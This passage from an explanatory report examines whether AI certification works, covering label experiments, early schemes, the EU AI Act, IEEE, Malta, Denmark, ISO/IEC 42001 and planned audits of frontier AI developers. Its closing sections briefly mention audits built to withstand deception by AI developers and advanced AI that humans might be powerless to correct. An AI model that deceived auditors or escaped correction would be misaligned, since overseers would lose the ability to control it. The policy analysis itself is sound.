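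The wording may be a better explanation. Participants in the robo-adviser study read that TÜV had checked the AI's standards and processes, but also that this "does not ensure that FinBot functions correctly". Participants in the British experiment read that a panel of experts had verified the system against criteria for trustworthy AI, with no such warning. If the warning made the difference, an honest description of what a certificate covers could make it much less appealing. Nobody varied the wording within one experiment, so this remains a guess.

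What people say about certificates may also not predict what they do. Tausch and colleagues cite survey research in which about 71% of investors who had used robo-advisers called professional designations or certification very important when choosing a financial adviser. In their own experiment, learning whether the investment had gone well or badly affected trust far more than the certificate did. However, such a track record doesn't help customers judge Potemkin attributes.

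### Products without a label

Premise 4 also requires customers to penalise systems that fail certification, but customers usually can't tell these from systems that never applied. In the British experiment, people who had seen a labelled system trusted the competence of an unlabelled one 0.30 points less than people who had seen no label, and their intention to use it was 0.29 points lower. This penalty was a little under half the size of the reward. Their ratings of the unlabelled system's goodwill and integrity were not significantly lower.

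Pfeuffer's findings are less encouraging for certification. People rated unlabelled products about the same as those with a yellow light, even though labelled and unlabelled products appeared in the same session. The two results are compatible, because de Almeida and colleagues told participants that the unlabelled system "has not received a certification label", while Pfeuffer's unlabelled products carried no such statement. Companies seldom advertise that a product lacks a certificate, so customers may need to know that it could have had one before they count the lack against it. This supports Cihon and colleagues' advice that a programme may have to promote itself so that customers know whom to penalise.

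How customers treat unlabelled products affects which developers volunteer for certification. Erlei and colleagues summarise a standard economic argument that honest disclosure should spread by itself if it is free and buyers can verify it. The best sellers disclose first. Buyers then expect less of everyone else, so the next-best sellers disclose too, and so on until only the worst have not. In practice the process often stops early. If buyers treat an unlabelled product like one with a yellow light, a developer expecting yellow gains nothing from an assessment and one expecting red would lose by it, so only developers confident of green have a reason to apply.

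Pfeuffer concludes that graded labels should be compulsory. The food-labelling research that Erlei and colleagues review offers some support for this. In that research, makers of good products label them voluntarily but makers of bad ones often don't, and compulsory labels shift demand by revealing the bad qualities.

Citing a 2006 report from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, Cihon and colleagues write that mandatory programmes show higher compliance but that some research finds voluntary ones more cost-effective. The OECD's 2003 report *Voluntary Approaches for Environmental Policy* was harsher, concluding from case studies that the environmental effectiveness of voluntary approaches is "often questionable" and their economic efficiency generally low. Neither report is about AI, but together they make it hard to assume that a voluntary scheme will achieve the same result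 at lower cost.

If every AI system on the market must hold the same pass-or-fail certificate, buyers can't use it to choose between them, and a developer gains nothing by exceeding the minimum. Compulsory graded certificates would avoid this, but assessors would have to apply several thresholds consistently instead of one. Requiring an assessment by law also doesn't make it accurate, as Gujarat's compulsory pollution audits showed.

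### Good certification or any certification

Cihon and colleagues add that customers "must demand good certification", which requires them to know something about AI and its risks. They suggest public courses as one way to teach customers.

The label experiments offer little evidence that ordinary buyers make this distinction. Pfeuffer told participants which seven criteria the traffic light covered but gave no thresholds for the colours, because none existed, and assigned the colours to products at random. People still trusted green more than red. Buyers can also read too much into a genuine seal. According to Tausch and colleagues, research from the early days of online shopping found that the WebTrust seal, which covered a site's business and security practices, raised shoppers' expectations of the products sold there.

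Participants in Pfeuffer's study who rated their own AI knowledge highly reacted more strongly to the labels, giving products with green labels better ratings and those with red labels worse ones. Pfeuffer treats this finding as exploratory, but it suggests that people who know more about AI may take labels more seriously, so educating customers might not help when the labels are wrong. None of these experiments offered participants both a strict label and a lax one, so they don't show whether people who know more about AI can recognise a good certifier.

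If individual buyers reward strict and lax certificates equally, developers have an incentive to choose the cheaper one. Businesses and governments may be more demanding, since they buy on a larger scale and can hire people to examine a certifier's methods. Several of the schemes that Cihon and colleagues reviewed relied on such customers, but these experiments all tested individuals.

### What developers do

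The label experiments used products that did not exist, so no label on them could be deserved or undeserved. The experiments show that a label can persuade people, but a false label would presumably have persuaded them just as well, and greater trust is a benefit only when the system merits it.

These experiments also did not include any developer that could change its practices. To test premise 5, researchers would have to follow developers from before certification until well after it, and compare them with similar developers that did not apply. Without the comparison group, they could easily credit the certificate with improvements that the applicants had already planned. King and colleagues had data of this kind for American factories, and found no significant improvement from ISO 14001 certification itself.

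Other industries offer more hopeful examples. Erlei and colleagues cite research in which prominently displayed hygiene grades led restaurants to improve their practices and customers to choose restaurants with better hygiene. Published report cards also changed how healthcare providers behaved, but one change was "risk selection", in which providers favour patients who will make their results look good. An AI developer could do something similar by submitting its safest product for certification, or by defining the certified use so narrowly that it excludes the difficult cases.

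The restaurant evidence probably applies less well to AI. Erlei and colleagues point out that most research on disclosure concerns goods whose quality customers can judge after buying them, and that these goods are comparatively simple to regulate. The owner of a restaurant with a poor hygiene grade knows roughly what to clean, and an inspector can check the kitchen in an afternoon. A developer seeking a certificate for fairness or security may have no such obvious task.

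## The seven schemes, what became of them, and more advanced AI

Cihon and colleagues found only seven AI certification schemes, through web searches, social media, colleagues and references in other documents. They describe the seven as largely representative of what existed, though not a complete list. They worked mainly from public documents and filled the gaps with three interviews with people from the organisations behind the schemes. Two of the schemes were only proposals, two were in development, and two had opened but not yet certified anyone. Only Elements of AI, an online course from Finland, had issued a substantial number of certificates.

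The ratings are therefore forecasts. Cihon and co-authors used management research to assess the plans for each scheme, and they say the ratings are their own judgments.

### How the authors rated them

Cihon and co-authors sorted the seven schemes into four categories, placing two schemes in more than one. They rated each category on how feasible it is, how accurate its certificates are likely to be (symbol-substance coupling), and how well its criteria are likely to serve its purpose (means-ends coupling).

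| Category | Schemes | Feasibility | Symbol-substance coupling | Means-ends coupling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-certification of AI systems | EU White Paper, low-risk uses | High | Low | Medium |
| Third-party certification of AI systems | EU White Paper, high-risk uses; IEEE; Malta; Turing Certification | Medium | Medium or high | Medium |
| Third-party certification of individuals | Queen's University; Elements of AI | Medium | Low | Low |
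| Third-party certification of organisations | Turing Certification; Danish label | Medium | High | Medium |

Self-certification is easy to run because it involves almost no one but the applicant, which is also why its certificates deserve little trust. Cihon and co-authors still give its criteria a medium rating, because developers who have to document their own practices may think harder about them.

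The entry "medium or high" reflects an inconsistency in the accepted manuscript of May 2021. Cihon and co-authors rate the accuracy of third-party certification of systems as medium in the text but high in the summary table. Medium fits their reasoning better, because they argue that outsiders can check a developer's claims and that demand for certified systems may encourage real compliance, but that assessment and enforcement can fall short in practice.

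Certificates for individuals did worst. Methods for making AI fair or explainable change quickly, so a certificate of knowledge soon goes out of date, and neither scheme required the continuing education that lawyers often need. It is also much easier to test what engineers know than whether they will behave well.

The high rating for certifying organisations is the least convincing. The authors justify it by saying that auditors already have robust methods for checking corporate governance and data security, and that companies know how to respond to them. But one of the two examples in this category never got beyond a proposal, and the authors criticise the other for having a single body set the criteria, review applications and carry out audits.

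### The White Paper becomes a law

The European Commission's 2020 White Paper on AI was the most important of the seven schemes and the first to go out of date. By August 2021, Schuett was referring readers of his summary to the proposed AI Act instead. The White Paper called for compulsory outside assessment of high-risk AI by "notified bodies", the organisations that member states already accredit to check products such as medical devices. For low-risk AI it suggested a voluntary label, which Cihon and co-authors interpreted as self-certification, though they acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous.

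The AI Act, which became law in 2024, has no such label, and it allows self-certification for much of the high-risk group. An AI system can count as high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that already needs an outside check under EU product law. The body that checks a medical device, for example, also checks the AI inside it. A system can also count as high-risk if it is meant for a purpose on the Act's list, such as screening job applicants, scoring credit or marking exams.

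For most purposes on the list, Article 43 lets the provider assess its own system. The provider checks its quality management and technical documentation against the Act's requirements, signs a declaration that the system conforms, and attaches the CE mark. Providers of biometric systems, such as those that recognise faces, may assess their own systems only if they have fully applied official European standards or specifications. Otherwise, a notified body must assess the system.

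So a company selling software that rejects job applicants can certify it without an outside assessor, although Cihon and co-authors rated this type of certification lowest for accuracy. They thought penalties and liability after the event could help, but were wary of relying on them for high-risk systems, because the first failure could be catastrophic. That worry applies more to a system that controls a power grid than to a hiring tool, which is more likely to harm many people gradually. The Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for providers that break these rules.

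There was also a practical reason to limit outside assessment. Cihon and co-authors had warned that notified bodies lacked the expertise and staff to judge AI, so developers might get certificates they hadn't earned. The Act's preamble likewise cites certifiers' limited experience, which is mostly in product safety, and presents the narrow role for third parties as suitable for an initial phase.

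None of this has been properly tested. *The National Law Review* reported in July 2026 that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

### An engineers' mark and its cheaper relative

IEEE, the engineers' association whose journal published the paper, was planning a quality mark for developers who followed a checklist of recommendations. It had not decided whether an auditor would verify applications. Cihon and co-authors advised IEEE to require audits or build consumer demand, to consider where a system would be used, and to offer separate marks for transparency, accountability and bias.

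The scheme became CertifAIEd. According to IEEE, a developer first agrees the scope of the assessment with IEEE's authorised experts, who then identify the system's ethical risks and the relevant criteria. The system is then assessed against those criteria and receives the mark if it passes. This process is more than a checklist and takes context into account. But IEEE allows an assessment to cover any or all of four sets of criteria (the three subjects above, plus privacy), so a buyer who sees the mark should ask which ones the assessors used.

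In November 2021, IEEE announced that Vienna had become the first city to earn the mark (IEEE 2021). IEEE had carried out its first real-world test of the process with Wiener Stadtwerke, the city-owned company that runs Vienna's public transport, energy supply and cemeteries. IEEE's European page still uses Vienna as its example when promoting the scheme. IEEE also lists about 300 authorised assessors, from Brazil to Malaysia, but the number of people qualified to assess AI products doesn't show that many products have passed.

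In 2026 IEEE also offered a lower tier, "assessed with IEEE CertifAIEd". Licensed assessors review a product on their own and submit the result to a registry, where the company pays $499 a year for a listing. IEEE states that these assessments do not meet the requirements for certification, and offers companies an upgrade for $2,999. A cheap first step could bring in small firms that a full assessment would put off. But the two logos carry the same brand name, and the label experiments gave little reason to think ordinary buyers would notice the difference.

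### Malta starts again

Malta's government opened its scheme in the summer of 2020. Each certificate covered an AI system for one use. Most applicants had to build in a "harness", software to control what happened when the system failed in specified ways, and a "forensic node", software to log its activity on a machine inside Malta. The Malta Digital Innovation Authority would review each application, and an accredited auditor would then confirm it. Cihon and co-authors liked the design because a dedicated regulator should make the certificates more accurate and the focus on one use should make the criteria fit better. Nobody had applied when they wrote the paper.

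The OECD's *AI Certification Programme* (2025), an entry in its database of national AI policies, lists Malta's scheme as inactive. After a review, Malta consulted on a new framework that matches the assessment to the risk. In April 2026 the regulator gave a "Mark of Credit" to the environment and energy ministry's AI pilot project for utilities.

The Malta Digital Innovation Authority's *Mark of Credit* (2026) means much less than its name might suggest. It recognises that the ministry satisfactorily completed an assessment in the regulator's "sandbox", a supervised setting for developing new technology. The assessment covered data privacy and security, the handling of changes, organisational structures, and alignment with Malta's ethical AI framework. The regulator judged any problems to be minor or non-critical, and says the mark is not a licence to operate. The period of validity is unclear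 because the cover gives the calendar year 2026, while the text gives one year from the date of issue and the letter is dated 16 April.

According to the Malta Digital Innovation Authority's *Recognitions*, an organisation undergoing a full audit may hire any registered auditor. Registration should exclude incompetent auditors, but letting the organisation choose gives auditors the same incentive that led Gujarat's auditors to please the plants they inspected.

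### Denmark's label and three smaller schemes

Three Danish business associations and the national consumer council were developing a label for companies' IT security and responsible use of data, including their use of algorithms. Cihon and co-authors saw a moral hazard in the plan to have one organisation, funded by certification fees, run the whole scheme. The Danish think tank DataEthics.eu had already made a similar complaint in *Danish Companies Behind Seal For Digital Responsibility* (2019). It objected that the business associations would run the secretariat that audited companies, in effect auditing themselves, and noted that a government commission had heard advice to make the auditing independent.

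The same article describes how the criteria were developed. A behavioural design firm emailed a multiple-choice questionnaire to 56 experts and dropped every item with an average score below "important". Cihon and co-authors recommend wide consultation of this kind, but it is better evidence of what experts value than of whether the resulting rules will work.

The label launched in September 2021 as the D-seal, with eight criteria, one of them on reliable algorithms and AI. DataEthics.eu's *Danish Labeling Program for Digital Accountability* notes that the secretariat still did the assessments, without independent external audits, but also carried out annual checks. The think tank was less critical by then and called this "a very good beginning". It was also no longer an outsider, since one of its people had joined the seal's advisory board and helped write three of the criteria.

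In 2018, Australia's chief scientist, Alan Finkel, proposed the Turing Certification for both developers and low-risk systems, modeled partly on the FairTrade label. Cihon and co-authors found no public discussion of it after 2019. Queen's University in Canada had announced a two-day course for executives, which the authors thought was too short for much substantive learning. Elements of AI gives a certificate to anyone who completes 90% of the exercises and scores at least 50% on them. With over 500,000 sign-ups, it was by far the most popular of the seven, but it teaches the public about AI and is not presented as a professional qualification.

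The best-publicised holders of these certificates provide almost no evidence that certification helps a careful AI developer win customers from a careless one. Vienna and the Maltese ministry are public bodies that don't compete for customers, and an early recipient of the D-seal was a small web shop that sells posters. They may still have benefited from being assessed, and the shop's chief executive said it had strengthened the company's data security.

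### Certifying the process

Cihon and co-authors noticed that none of the seven schemes certified the process of developing AI. Some examined the process, but they certified only systems, people or organisations. Malta, for example, asked applicants how they developed and maintained their systems. The authors thought this was a serious gap because many Potemkin attributes are facts about the process. They hoped that early work at the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) might eventually fill the gap.

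The result, ISO/IEC 42001, came out in December 2023. It requires an organisation to adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, act on what it finds, and audit itself regularly. An annex lists 38 controls, and the organisation must justify leaving any out. A separate certification body checks whether the organisation meets the standard.

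Suprema, which makes access-control equipment, has a certificate covering the AI that its door readers use to recognise people. The trade article *Suprema Obtains ISO/IEC 42001 Certification for AI Management Systems* explains that the standard assesses the company's policies, risk management, accountability and oversight, but not how well its products perform. A building manager can infer from the certificate that Suprema has procedures for managing AI risks, but not how often its readers let in the wrong person.

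ISO/IEC 42001 therefore fills only part of the gap. It covers the procedures an organisation is supposed to follow every time, while a customer may want to know what happened in one case. A developer could have a sound testing procedure, show its auditor several projects that followed it, and still cut the tests short for the next release because of a deadline. Plants certified under ISO 14001 were dirtier than their peers, which is another reason not to treat a certified management system as a sign of better results.

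Cihon and co-authors also criticised most schemes for treating AI as a single technology, whether it translated text or recognised faces, and for ignoring differences between sectors such as healthcare and transport. ISO/IEC 42001 is just as broad, since any kind of organisation can use it. The AI Act is more specific, because its duties depend on what a system is for.

### Certificates for AI that keeps changing

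Technical criteria for AI go out of date, so Cihon and co-authors recommend emphasising what lasts longer. Principles such as fairness will still matter when today's methods are obsolete, and companies, executives and citizens will still be involved. A scheme could therefore require ethics training for developers, although the training's effect is hard to check. Malta seems to have moved in this direction. Its first scheme prescribed particular software, but for the ministry's mark in 2026, its regulator mostly checked how the ministry organises and controls its work.

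For criteria that must be technical, Cihon and co-authors suggest that an expert body review them periodically, that schemes set aside money for research, and that a scheme close automatically if nobody updates its criteria. Individual certificates need expiry dates too. Otherwise products certified under old and new criteria will carry the same mark, and buyers will not know which criteria a product met.

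Cihon and co-authors would also extend certification to AI research. Universities already have boards that approve studies on human subjects, and similar boards could review AI research for its likely effects on society as well as for harm to participants. But researchers often cannot tell in advance which techniques will turn out well, so the paper concludes that here too certification should concentrate on people and institutions.

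This idea matters most for systems that match or exceed human intelligence in many domains. Certifying the research programmes behind them could help rival developers trust one another. If governments were developing the systems, the authors suggest an international regime like those that monitor nuclear, chemical and biological materials. The certificates would have to be unusually accurate, because a developer that trusts a false one may hold back while its rival races ahead, which is worse than a customer ending up with a poor product. Rivals would also have to show an assessor their most secret work, and AI companies have been reluctant to open up even products already on sale.

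Cihon and co-authors do not think certification would work on such systems once they exist, because humans "could be powerless to take corrective actions". A certificate can help only if somebody can refuse the system, change it or switch it off after learning that it has failed. Certification would therefore need to happen during development, while humans are still in control.

### Auditors for the leading developers

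Recent plans for checking the most advanced developers follow that logic, but they mostly involve audits rather than certificates. An audit is an examination that can cover many questions and end without a verdict, and its findings can stay private. A certificate is a statement to an audience that something met stated criteria. An audit can provide the evidence for a certificate, but either can exist without the other. *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness*, by the NTIA, a US government agency that advises on technology policy, cites a narrower definition of certification, in which an independent body must make the statement. This definition would exclude the self-assessment that the AI Act allows.

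Schuett's later work moved towards audits. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025), he, Aidan Homewood and other co-authors considered how an outside party could check whether a company follows its published safety framework, the document that explains how it will manage the risks of its most advanced models. They argue that such reviews could improve compliance and reassure outsiders, but could also create security risks, cost money and damage a company's reputation. They compare options for who should do the review, what it should cover and how much the company should publish. But the company writes its own framework, so even an accurate finding that it follows a weak one would not be very reassuring.

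In their 2026 paper on auditing, Brundage and colleagues also propose evaluating companies against outside standards. They would grade audits by "AI Assurance Levels", which range from audits of limited duration to continuous checking designed to withstand deception. Outsiders could then see how thorough an audit was, which they can't learn from an ordinary pass-or-fail certificate.

On 3 December 2026, the US government's AI task force agreed deadlines with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX under an accord the companies had signed in September. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reported that the six are to hire outside auditors by 31 December, with January deadlines for control standards and board reviews. The accord is nonbinding, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First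 Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), and Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, adds that a company faces no penalty for missing a deadline.

Outside auditors with real access would be a considerable advance on the one-off arrangements that Brundage and colleagues describe. However, the companies will hire their own auditors, as the plants in Gujarat did under the old rules, and the auditors are due to be in place before the control standards are. Without agreed standards, an auditor can still look for problems and report them to the company, but it can't issue a meaningful certificate until somebody decides what the company must do to pass.
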